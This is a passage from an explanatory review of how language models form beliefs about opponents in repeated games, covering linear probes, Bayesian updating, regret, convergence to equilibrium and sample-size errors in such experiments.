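As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The numbers carry no labels. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to translate them into something meaningful, such as the probability that the opponent will choose A:

f(h) = Wh + b.

Here h is the list of activations, W contains a weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. A final step converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The probing team recorded activations from 4,000 simulated games just before the model produced its action letter. They fitted the probe on 65 percent of the games, chose its settings on 15 percent and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They did not change the language model.

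The team calls the probe's output the model's internal belief. The term means only that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations, and the model might not use that information when it chooses.

In most of the tests, the internal beliefs that the probes detected were more accurate than what the models reported when asked directly about the opponent. Researchers who rely on a model's own account may therefore underestimate how much it has inferred.

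The researchers also had to rule out that the probe was doing the inference itself. Activations contain traces of the whole prompt, so a probe could in principle find the opponent's moves there and count them. They therefore trained a second linear formula directly on the raw history and payoffs, without any language model, and compared it with the probe for Llama 3.1 70B. The formula estimated the opponent's probability of choosing A almost as well as the probe did, since this takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or at telling which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The probe did much better than chance on both, so Llama must have done some of the inference before the probe read its activations.

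### The first and latest rounds stand out

In another test on Llama 3.1 70B, the team trained probes to recover each of the opponent's past moves from the activations in round 15, and measured how much training this took. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover, with nearly perfect accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data. Moves from the middle of the game took the most training.

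This pattern resembles the way people remember the beginning and end of a list best. It would be harmful against an opponent who chooses each action with a fixed probability, because every round is then equally good evidence. Suppose the opponent chose A in rounds 1 and 14 and B in the twelve rounds between. It chose A 14 percent of the time, but a player who gave the first and last rounds three times the weight of the others would estimate 33 percent.

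The experiment does not show that Llama weights the rounds this way when it chooses, because a move can be easy to find in the activations and still have little effect on the next action. The team suggests that an opponent could exploit the pattern by cooperating at the start and end of a game and defecting in between, but did not test this.

### Updating a belief round by round

To study how beliefs change, the team told the model that its opponent was one of two types and gave the strategy of each. In an example prompt, type 1 chooses A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, says how far each new move should shift the odds between them. On a logarithmic scale, the expected update after the opponent's action aₜ is

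Λₜ = log [π₁(aₜ) / π₂(aₜ)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two types would choose that action. If the opponent chooses A, the update is log(0.28 / 0.63) = −0.81. A player who started with even odds should now give type 1 a probability of 31 percent. If the opponent then chooses B, the update is log(0.72 / 0.37) = 0.67, and the probability rises to 46 percent.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which is the correlation between the expected belief updates and those the model makes. The paper calculates the expected updates from the model's own probabilities for the evidence, whereas the probing team calculated them from the strategies in the prompt. A correlation does not show whether the updates are the right size, so the team also fitted a line to the expected and actual updates. A slope of 1 means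 that the model changes its belief by the right amount, and a lower slope means that it changes its belief too little.

In the first rounds, Llama's internal beliefs moved in the right direction by about the right amount. By round 10, the coefficient for the models' internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama's slope was below 1, which means its beliefs moved too little. With a slope of one half, seeing A in the example would lower the probability of type 1 from 50 to 40 percent instead of 31. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent than their internal beliefs at the start, and they also deteriorated.

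If the opponent in the example is type 1, each round adds an average of 0.25 to the log-odds in favor of that type. After ten rounds, an ideal observer would typically reach odds of about 12 to 1, and further rounds would still add evidence.

Other experiments differ on the direction of the errors. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models a series of 100 coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about the coin predicts heads with probability (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far), which is 80 percent after seven heads in eight flips. Small models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones, up to 70 billion parameters, often moved too far towards 0 or 100. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most errors to poor starting beliefs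 and find that the models update them in a broadly sound way.

Models may have more trouble using evidence from an opponent's choices than evidence from coin flips. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs in two-player poker with two benchmarks, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The beliefs were closer to the cards-only benchmark by a reliable but small margin, which suggests that the model gave the opponent's actions too little weight.

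### When the inference takes several steps

The probing team made the opponent's type harder to identify in three stages:

- With one inference step, the two types had different fixed strategies, and the model only had to match the recorded moves to one of them.
- With two steps, rounds were either blue or red, and each type had a separate strategy for each color.
- With three steps, the prompt gave a payoff matrix for each type instead of a strategy. The model had to work out the equilibrium of both games and then match the moves to one of the equilibrium strategies.

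Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75 percent of the time with one step and less than 65 percent with two. With three steps, accuracy leveled off or fell further, in some cases almost to chance (50 percent). The models could separately infer an opponent's strategy and a game's equilibrium, but they had trouble combining the two.

The team notes that when the number of steps changes, the evidence in the record can also be weaker. In their example with three steps, the equilibrium strategies choose A with probabilities of 51 and 70 percent, much closer together than 28 and 63 percent. Each round then contains about a third as much evidence about the type, so even an ideal observer would make more mistakes.

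When the team added the payoffs to all three versions, the share of best replies fell from the one-step version to the two-step version. It then rose to 94 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Qwen3 in the three-step version, even though the models' beliefs were least accurate there. The team suggests that the models may have chosen directly from the history and the payoffs without identifying the opponent's type. Ties may also be a simpler explanation. An opponent who mixes A and B in equilibrium makes the other player indifferent between the two actions. In the three-step example, A and B both earn the model about 6.4 points if the opponent is type 1, so a high score on such games may depend more on how the researchers treated ties than on skill.

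### From belief to choice

To measure how well models use their beliefs, the probing team calculated the best reply to each decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. In 1,000 games, the best reply had the higher expected payoff about 95 percent of the time. The team calls this the belief-action gap.

Llama 3.1 70B's score was 34.4 percent of the way from that of random play to that of optimal play. If random play earned 5 points a round and optimal play earned 6, Llama would earn 5.34, while a player who always made the best reply to Llama's decoded belief would earn about 5.97.

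The team compared payoffs using the probabilities that a model assigned to A and B, so a model that gives the better action a probability of 90 percent earns slightly less on average than a player who always chooses it. The 95 percent figure therefore does not mean that the models chose wrongly in 95 percent of games. The gap remained, however, when the team used only each model's most likely action.

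Part of the gap also has nothing to do with beliefs. In half of all games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one example prompt, A pays 4.2 or 4.4 and B pays 9.6 or 7.9, so B is the best reply to any belief about the opponent. A model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs correctly, and better information about its opponent would not help.

One cause of the poor choices is a preference for certain letters. When A was the best reply to Llama's internal belief, the model often gave A a probability above 90 percent. When B was the best reply, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A remained when the team listed B first, so list position was not the cause. An experimenter who always labels cooperation A could mistake this preference for a tendency to cooperate.

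The team also used the probes to test whether the model's internal beliefs affect its choices. They added a probe's weights to the activations, which pushed them in the direction that the probe classifies as a particular opponent strategy, and checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when the opponent really plays that way. In the repeated games this happened in about 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance, so the internal beliefs do influence the choice, but only weakly.

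Writing the belief into the prompt had a much stronger effect. It changed the choices considerably and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise payoffs.

Researchers have described the same gap under other names. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes predicting a partner's behavior from adapting to it, and reports that models can do well at either one and poorly at the other, even with very simple partners in matrix games. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in bandits and illustrates it by having Gemma 2 27B calculate the values that should decide its choice and then choose.

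### Beliefs in written reasoning

The models in the main probing experiments answered with a single letter. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* instead studies a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, that writes out its reasoning as it plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. It was shown the latest ten rounds and told that there was a 70 percent chance of another round.

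The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, which strategy the opponent was using and whether it would cooperate or defect. The table shows how often the model identified the opponent's strategy and how likely it was to choose the best action, before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
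|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choices against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it made them much worse. The model can play well against a random opponent without recognizing that the opponent is random, because defection is the best action and also what the model tends to choose when unsure. Tit-for-tat is the only one of the five opponents with which lasting cooperation is possible but hard to justify from a record full of defections.

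Beliefs usually settled before actions did. Against a constant defector, the model's belief reached its final value a median of 29 percent of the way through its reasoning text, compared with 88 percent against tit-for-tat. The choice settled at about 98 percent in all cases. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that the model ended with the wrong belief about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in the same text. In one round, it was almost certain that it faced tit-for-tat, but abandoned this correct answer after rereading one of its own past defections.

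The wrong belief then reinforced itself through the record. The model defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, and the ten visible rounds filled with mutual defection. The model's average belief in tit-for-tat fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent. Once all ten visible rounds show mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a constant defector or a grim trigger that has already fired, however those rounds are written.

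Even then, defecting is not always the best choice. With a 70 percent chance of another round, continued mutual defection yields an expected 3.3 points. Returning to cooperation yields an expected 7 points against tit-for-tat, since the player gets 0 once and then 3 in each later round. A player who tests the opponent with two rounds of cooperation loses an expected 1.7 points if the opponent is a constant defector, so the test is worthwhile if the player thinks there is at least a 32 percent chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. A model that defects whenever it thinks the opponent is more likely to be a constant defector makes a mistake in its choice as well as in its inference.

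### Newer and larger models

The probing team could not read the activations of closed models, but they repeated the tests that rely on stated beliefs on GPT-5.4 mini and on two models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the opponent's type | Worse as steps increase | Better with two steps than with one |
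| Bayesian coherence over a game | Declines | Declines more slowly |
| Letter bias | Favors B | Mostly gone |

The study also compared payoffs for GPT-5.4 mini. When each player had two actions, the best reply to the model's stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of games, compared with 28.1 percent when each player had three. The model's actions therefore matched its beliefs less well in the slightly larger games. The study did not report this comparison for GPT-5 or Claude, and all three models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

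Reasoning also makes a large difference outside games. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal observer's. With reasoning, the newer models calculated the right probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal observer throughout. The task had at most six pieces of evidence, so it does not show whether models would stay this accurate over a long game.

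Reasoning models can also choose well when they already have a belief about their opponent. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) told models how deeply their opponent would reason in three games. Most of the reasoning models found the best reply, and many of the errors in one game came from arithmetic. The games were one-shot, so the models did not have to infer anything from past play.

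*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) compares how models act when given a description of their opponent and when they must infer the same information from a record of its past actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played four one-shot games. Given the description, three of the models chose the correct action 71 to 93 percent of the time, while Claude, which tended to stop one step of reasoning short, did so 41 to 54 percent of the time. Given a list of 30 past actions instead, all four models chose correctly more than 80 percent of the time in one game, but only 55–66 percent, 10–18 percent and under 3 percent of the time in the other three.

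The lowest score may partly reflect how the test was scored. In that game, two players each ask for 1 to 20 points. If the requests add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80 percent of that request and the other gets nothing. An opponent who reasons two steps deep asks for 18, and Zhang and Sarkar count 17 as the correct reply. But they added random variation to the past actions. By their formula, even at the least noisy setting, this opponent asks for 18 only 43 percent of the time and for less in nearly all other cases. Against those requests, asking for 17 would earn about 5.8 points on average and asking for 14 about 10, so a model that replied sensibly to the listed actions would be marked wrong.

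Their results also show that, at the deepest level of reasoning, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly but in 64 of 80 trials still chose the action of a player who does not reason about the opponent at all.

### What the two steps imply for the record

Nobody has run these tests with the same history in different formats, so the effects of format described here are inferences. Statistics should help a model most when it has to infer how its opponent plays. A line such as "the opponent chose A in 9 of 14 rounds" removes the need to count and gives the middle rounds the same weight as the first and last. This works only when the order of moves does not matter, as with the memoryless opponents in the probing experiments.

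Adding statistics to the record may not change a model's choice. Writing a belief about the opponent's strategy into the prompt is similar to adding statistics, and it changed the models' moves without reliably improving their payoffs. To guide the choice directly, the record would have to include the value of each action, for example the expected payoff of A and B given how often the opponent has played each action. The regrets in the routing game came close to this.

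The way the record is presented may also affect a model's beliefs. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either all in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation that also contained the models' earlier replies. The beliefs differed between the two formats, most of all in the smallest models. Filbry and colleagues found that probabilities from separate conversations often contradicted one another, while those from a single conversation were mostly consistent in the stronger models. When each round of a repeated game uses a fresh prompt, the model forms its belief anew. An experimenter could make the beliefs more consistent by including the latest one with the history, but a mistaken belief about tit-for-tat would then appear in every later prompt, along with the defections it had already caused.

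## When repeated play settles into an equilibrium

After enough rounds, many pairs and groups of models stop changing how they play. Researchers often call this convergence, but use the word for three different results. Game theorists have two main arguments for expecting learning players to reach an equilibrium, and researchers have applied both to language models.

### Three meanings of convergence

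Play converges to a stage-game equilibrium if the moves in each late round form, at least approximately, a Nash equilibrium of the single game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Play converges to a repeated-game equilibrium if no player could gain by switching to another strategy for the whole game, given how the others would react. Play is merely stable if the moves, or a repeating pattern of moves, no longer change, whether or not a player could gain by changing strategy.

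The table applies these tests to three pairs of players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Players | Moves in every round | Stage-game equilibrium | Repeated-game equilibrium | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two constant defectors | DD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two grim-trigger players | CC | No | Yes, if another round is at least 50 percent likely | Yes |
| Two constant cooperators | CC | No | No | Yes |

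Lasting cooperation can pass the repeated-game test even though it always fails the stage-game test. The two cooperating pairs leave identical records, but the constant cooperators are not in equilibrium because either could defect in every round and collect 5 points a round instead of 3. An experimenter therefore has to see what follows a defection to tell whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

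### Forcing a defection

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran such a test with Google's Gemini Pro. They used a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers everyone's profit per unit. With two firms producing x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns

x₁ (15 − x₁ − x₂).

In the Nash equilibrium of the single game, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, both earn 28.1, the best they can do together. But a firm that expects the other to produce 3.75 does best by producing 5.625, which earns it 31.6.

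In one game, both agents started at 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in round 2, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. In another test, the researchers forced one firm up to 5.625 in round 6. The agent running the other firm raised its own output to 5, and returned to 3.75 after the researchers forced its rival down to 2.5. When the agent produces 5, its rival can earn at most 25 per round, about 3.1 less than under cooperation. Cheating for one round gains about 3.5, so two rounds of this punishment would make it unprofitable. The agent therefore punished cheating as a repeated-game equilibrium requires, though the evidence is a single forced deviation.

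Cooperation also weakened as the known end of the game approached. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. By contrast, GPT-4 did not change its play at the end of the ten-round games run by Akata and colleagues.

The outcome depended heavily on the prompt:

- Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round only went to the stage-game equilibrium.
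- Agents told to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds changed their moves slowly, and where they ended up depended on their random first moves.
- Agents not told the number of rounds played unstably, as if switching at random between short-term and long-term thinking.
- Agents told how cooperation would benefit everyone, and advised to signal it, match it and punish exploitation, cooperated.

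The last prompt describes the cooperative strategy almost completely, so its success shows that Gemini can carry out such a strategy but not that it would find one unaided. Yao and colleagues report three trials for the main test of that prompt and mostly single games for the rest.

They also found that groups behaved erratically when the record gave only the sum of everyone's actions. They consider this irrational because a player's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum. That is true within one round, but over many rounds, a player who wants to reward or punish others needs to know who did what. A total of 12 units from three firms could mean 4 each, or 3, 3 and 6. With more than two players, a record of totals omits information that a cooperative equilibrium may need.

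### Learning without regret

The older argument for convergence uses cumulative regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A player has no regret in the long run if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if cumulative regret is 10 points after 100 rounds and 100 points after 10,000, regret per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

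If every player learns in this way, the overall record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Write σ(a) for the share of rounds in which the players chose the combination of actions a. The shares form a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

Σₐ σ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σₐ σ(a) uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in a. The left side is what player i earned per round, and the right side is what it would have earned by always choosing a′. The largest gap between the right side and the left side is player i's cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. If that quotient shrinks to zero or below for everyone, the condition holds in the limit.

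Having no regret is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. In the matching game, where players earn 1 point for the same pick, suppose both pick A in 30 percent of rounds, both pick B in 30 percent, and they differ in the other 40 percent, with each player picking A in half of those rounds. Each player averages 0.6 points, while always picking A or always picking B would have averaged 0.5. Neither player has any regret, although they fail to match in 40 percent of rounds.

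In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, only mutual defection satisfies the condition. Every cooperative move adds regret, so a player's regret per round can approach zero only if its rate of cooperation does too. No-regret learning therefore leads to the stage-game equilibrium, and lasting cooperation counts as a failure in a study that measures regret.

The herding in the routing game fails even this weaker test, because the 17 drivers who keep switching routes as a group have a cumulative regret of 75 points a round.

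### The regret of GPT-4

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. All five models are now old, but the study is still a useful test of the theory. In each round, the model gave a probability for each of its actions. The next prompt then included the full record of past rounds, with what every action would have earned in each. The models were told to maximise their total reward, and the prompt did not mention regret.

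The models saw only what each of their own actions would have earned on average against the opponents' current probabilities, not the payoff table or the opponents' moves. The researchers tested six kinds of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs each, as well as 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. Games normally lasted 25 rounds.

Twenty-five rounds are too few to observe the long-run growth of regret, so Park and colleagues used two indirect checks. First, they counted how often the average regret per round fell from one round to the next. If falls and rises were equally likely, at least 17 falls in 24 steps would occur about 3 percent of the time. Second, they fitted a growth curve, t^β, to regret and checked whether the exponent β was below 1.

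The models' regret passed these checks in every type of game. It was often lower than that of two standard algorithms with proven no-regret guarantees, and sometimes negative. But a player whose average regret never approaches zero can also pass. If cumulative regret is 10 + 2t after t rounds, average regret falls every round and the fitted exponent is below 1, but the average always stays above 2 points a round. The checks therefore show that the models improved, but they don't establish that average regret would approach zero.

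In some cases, the games also made the right choice easy to see. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns 1 point more than cooperation. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a line of the record would give 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Every line favors defection, as with the regrets that led GPT-4o to the bridge route. The record never showed how an opponent reacted, so the models could not see a reason to cooperate.

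The researchers used GPT-4o for longer tests without opponents. In the 500-round tests, they saved tokens by giving it each action's total payoff instead of the record of past rounds. When payoffs were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, GPT-4o's regret grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for the two algorithms. Between rounds 25 and 500, regret per round falls by about a third with an exponent of 0.85 and by about 70 percent with an exponent of 0.60.

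### Where regret stayed high

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two sequences of payoffs designed to be difficult. In one, the better action alternated, but with enough noise to obscure the pattern. In the other, losses were set after the model gave its probabilities, with 10 points lost for the action it favored and none for the other. A model that gave one action a probability of 80 percent would lose 8 points a round on average. Always playing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5, because the two losses add up to 10 in every round. The model's regret would therefore grow by at least 3 points a round unless it spread its choices more evenly. Over 20 runs of each test, the researchers could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

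This test is harsher than most games, because an opponent in an ordinary game cannot see the player's probabilities before moving. But an opponent who has learned to predict the player could come close to knowing them.

GPT-4 did better than the algorithms when the pattern was clear. In one test, the better action alternated for the first 100 or 200 rounds and then stayed the same until round 500. With the full record, GPT-4 spotted the alternation and the change, and its regret was negative at first and then grew slowly. With only the total for each action, its regret was much larger than that of the algorithms. The totals are equal after any even number of alternating rounds, so they don't reveal the pattern. Park and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but they ran the test at temperature 0 on fixed sequences, so the runs hardly varied. The result is therefore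 strong evidence about these sequences but little evidence about others.

### Why a language model might learn this way

Park and colleagues explain the low regret with a model of human choice called quantal response. In this model, a player adds up the past payoffs of each action, adds some random noise to each total, and picks the action with the highest result. This is nearly the same as the no-regret algorithm follow-the-perturbed-leader. The noise matters because a player who always picks the action with the highest past total is easy to exploit.

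They prove that a model could learn the quantal response rule from ordinary text. Suppose the training text contains people's choices, each the best one for a preference that the rest of the text reveals only imperfectly. Under certain assumptions about the noise, a model trained to predict such text will follow the rule, even when payoffs change unpredictably. The researchers call this explanation hypothetical because the companies do not publish their training data. When they fitted the rule to GPT-4's choices, it predicted them well where regret was low and badly in the two failure cases.

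The models' written explanations partly fit the rule, since they often cite sums or averages and the aim of staying unpredictable. Trying to be unpredictable can lower a model's payoff. In one example, one action had earned about 3.5 points more than the other in each of the five rounds, but the model still gave the worse action a probability of 20 percent so that an opponent couldn't exploit it. If it continued to do this, it would lose about 0.7 points a round and its regret would keep growing.

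### What the record must contain for low regret

A player can calculate regret only if it knows what its other actions would have earned. In most games with language models, it can work this out if the prompt contains the payoff rules and the opponent's moves, but not if the rules are missing and the record contains only the player's own actions and payoffs.

Park and colleagues had the program estimate the missing numbers. It divides the loss from the chosen action by the probability of choosing it and enters zero for every other action. If an action loses 6 points and the model chooses it a quarter of the time, the program records a loss of 24 in one round out of four and 0 in the others, which averages 6. On the five-button bandit of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, this eliminated GPT-4o's suffix failures, which had occurred in 20 percent of runs.

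This kind of learning does not require the order of past rounds, since follow-the-perturbed-leader uses only the totals. The order helps when the opponent follows a pattern, as in the alternating test.

### Learning by updating beliefs

The other argument for convergence concerns players who form beliefs about each other's whole strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update such beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the best reply to them eventually play as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. John Nachbar later showed that players cannot, in general, learn and reply perfectly after every possible history. Thomas Norman avoided this problem in 2022 by requiring accurate beliefs and good replies only along the path that play actually takes.

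Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the argument to language models, which choose partly at random instead of calculating the best reply. Here the player draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays the best reply to it. A player that sees a 90 percent chance that its opponent plays tit-for-tat and a 10 percent chance that it always defects will, on average, act as if it faced a constant defector in one draw out of ten.

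Kang shows that the expected loss from drawing a hypothesis is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ:

D = 1 − Σ p²,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the hypotheses. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, and D is a loss per round in discounted terms. In the example, D is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. If the player becomes 99 percent sure of tit-for-tat, D falls to 0.02. As beliefs concentrate on one hypothesis, or on several that call for the same reply, the random draw stops mattering.

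The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The player's initial beliefs must not rule out anything that its opponents really do. For players who draw hypotheses, the opponent's true strategy must be on a finite list that the player considers.
- The evidence must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different reply.
- The game must not belong to a class called MM*. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed move loses to an opponent's best reply, although a random mix of the three breaks even, and the proof excludes such games.
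- The players must actually carry out the plan they select after each history.

Under these assumptions, the players' actual play eventually comes as close as desired to play in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The opponent is learning too, so its behavior keeps changing. Kang correctly argues that it still follows one fixed strategy, because its way of learning determines how it responds to every possible history. But this makes the first assumption much more demanding, because the list must then contain the opponent's way of learning, not just simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. In the early rounds, an opponent that draws hypotheses at random may not behave like any of the simple strategies on the list.

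The result also does not establish how many rounds convergence takes or which equilibrium the players reach. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria when players are patient, so the result cannot be used to predict a cooperation rate.

Kang also proves that players who look only one round ahead end up in an equilibrium of the stage game if they choose the best reply to the move they predict from their opponent and their predictions become accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they defect whatever they predict. Their procedure is an idealised version of Akata and colleagues' social chain-of-thought method, which does not force the model to choose the best reply for the current round.

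### Five games with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, playing against a copy of itself. Each setting had 20 independent games. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, and after that each further round had a 75 percent chance of being played. The scores cover only rounds 190 to 200.

The five games were the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma, and three games about markets or welfare. In the promotion game, two sellers choose among a regular price, a promotion and a price war. In the Samaritan game, one player decides whether to help and the other whether to work. In the lemons game, a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

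Three decision rules used the same model and the same record of past moves. Under the plain rule, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. Under predict-then-act, it first predicted the opponent's move. Under belief sampling, the model named one opponent strategy from a list, and a program simulated several replies to that strategy and chose the best.

The table shows two scores, in percent. The "any equilibrium" score counts rounds that match either a stage-game equilibrium or a cooperative repeated-game equilibrium. The "named path" score counts only the moves prescribed by one cooperative strategy. For this score, the prompt described that strategy and said that the opponent was likely to follow it.

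| Game | Any equilibrium: plain | Predict-then-act | Belief sampling | Named path: plain | Predict-then-act | Belief sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Promotion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Samaritan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Lemons | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

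The "any equilibrium" score is easy to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so players who chose at random would score 50 percent. The plain rule's score of zero in the lemons game is more informative, because in every late round either the buyer bought poor goods or good ones went unsold, and neither outcome is an equilibrium.

Only belief sampling followed the named cooperative path. Kang takes this as support for the theory, and the zeros fit its prediction that players who look one round ahead cannot sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. The high scores for belief sampling are weaker evidence that language models learn their way to an equilibrium, because both copies already knew from the prompt what to expect from each other and did not have to learn it from the record. Kang describes the test as one of carrying out a strategy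 once favorable beliefs are in place. Also, the program, not the model, compared the long-run value of the possible replies, which is the step where language models often fail.

In a further experiment, the players did not know the payoffs and received only noisy reports of their own earnings. Belief sampling followed the equilibrium path named in the prompt in 73 to 79 percent of late rounds, compared with at most 15 percent for the other rules. The plain rule still matched an equilibrium in every late round of the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, but it never followed the named path. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both copies defected in every late round.

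### Whether models update beliefs well enough

The Bayesian argument depends on beliefs improving as evidence accumulates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, however, the models' belief updates drifted away from Bayes' rule and became too small as the matrix games went on. The drift was faster in a larger version of two-player poker and in a game of hidden identities, where agreement with Bayes' rule fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn.

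Updates that are too small delay convergence but don't necessarily prevent it. In the earlier example, one type of opponent chooses A with a probability of 28 percent and the other with a probability of 63 percent. An ideal observer needs about 18 rounds to become 99 percent sure which type it faces, and an observer whose updates are half the right size needs about 37.

The problem is worse if the updates keep shrinking. Suppose they halve every ten rounds, and the two types choose A 51 and 70 percent of the time, so that each round initially adds only 0.08 to the log-odds of the true type. The log-odds then never exceed about 1.6, which limits the player's confidence to about 83 percent however long the game lasts. A player who draws hypotheses would keep picking the wrong one in about one draw out of six. The measurements cover too few rounds to tell whether updates shrink in this way.

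Shortening the record has a similar effect. A model that sees only the latest ten rounds and forms its belief afresh each time is no surer in round 500 than in round 11. A model that writes its belief down and reads it in the next round could keep growing surer, as long as the belief is right.

The assumption that evidence will rule out the wrong strategies can fail when the prompt gives only outcome counts. An opponent who copies the player's previous move and one who cooperates at random two thirds of the time can produce the same counts, but they call for opposite replies.

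Extra memory does not always help either. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), models had to discover a game's rules by trial and error. Even with a memory system that retrieved past experience, their joint play showed only a slight trend towards the Nash equilibrium without further training.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports a case in which play settles because a belief is wrong. Over time, the games against tit-for-tat split into those where the model recognised its opponent and cooperated, and those where it did not recognise it and kept defecting.

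In the second group of games, the model predicts that its opponent will always defect, and the opponent does defect in every round. The model also defects, which is the best reply to such an opponent. The path of play is that of a Nash equilibrium, which is all that Kang's conclusion requires. These games can look like successful convergence, but the model earns 1 point a round where it could earn 3, and only cooperating again would reveal this.

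## What goes wrong in these experiments

Several errors recur in experiments on repeated games with language models. Each can make a result look stronger or more general than it is, and most are easy to avoid.

### Counting every round as a separate observation

An experimenter who runs 30 games of ten rounds and records one player's moves has 300 decisions. But a player who has defected five times in a row will probably defect again, so the sixth defection adds little evidence. The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would measure the cooperation rate just as precisely. If each game has m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between any two decisions in the same game, it equals

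total decisions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, the 300 decisions give only as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 300 / 8.2, or about 37, independent decisions. At a cooperation rate of around 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is then 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for 300 independent decisions.

Recording the second player's moves as well adds little information. It brings the total to 600 decisions, 20 per game, but if the two players' moves correlate as strongly as one player's own moves, the effective sample size is 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), still about 37. Longer games also add little, because with a correlation of 0.8, 30 games are equivalent to at most 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 independent decisions, however long they last. Running 60 games doubles that limit.

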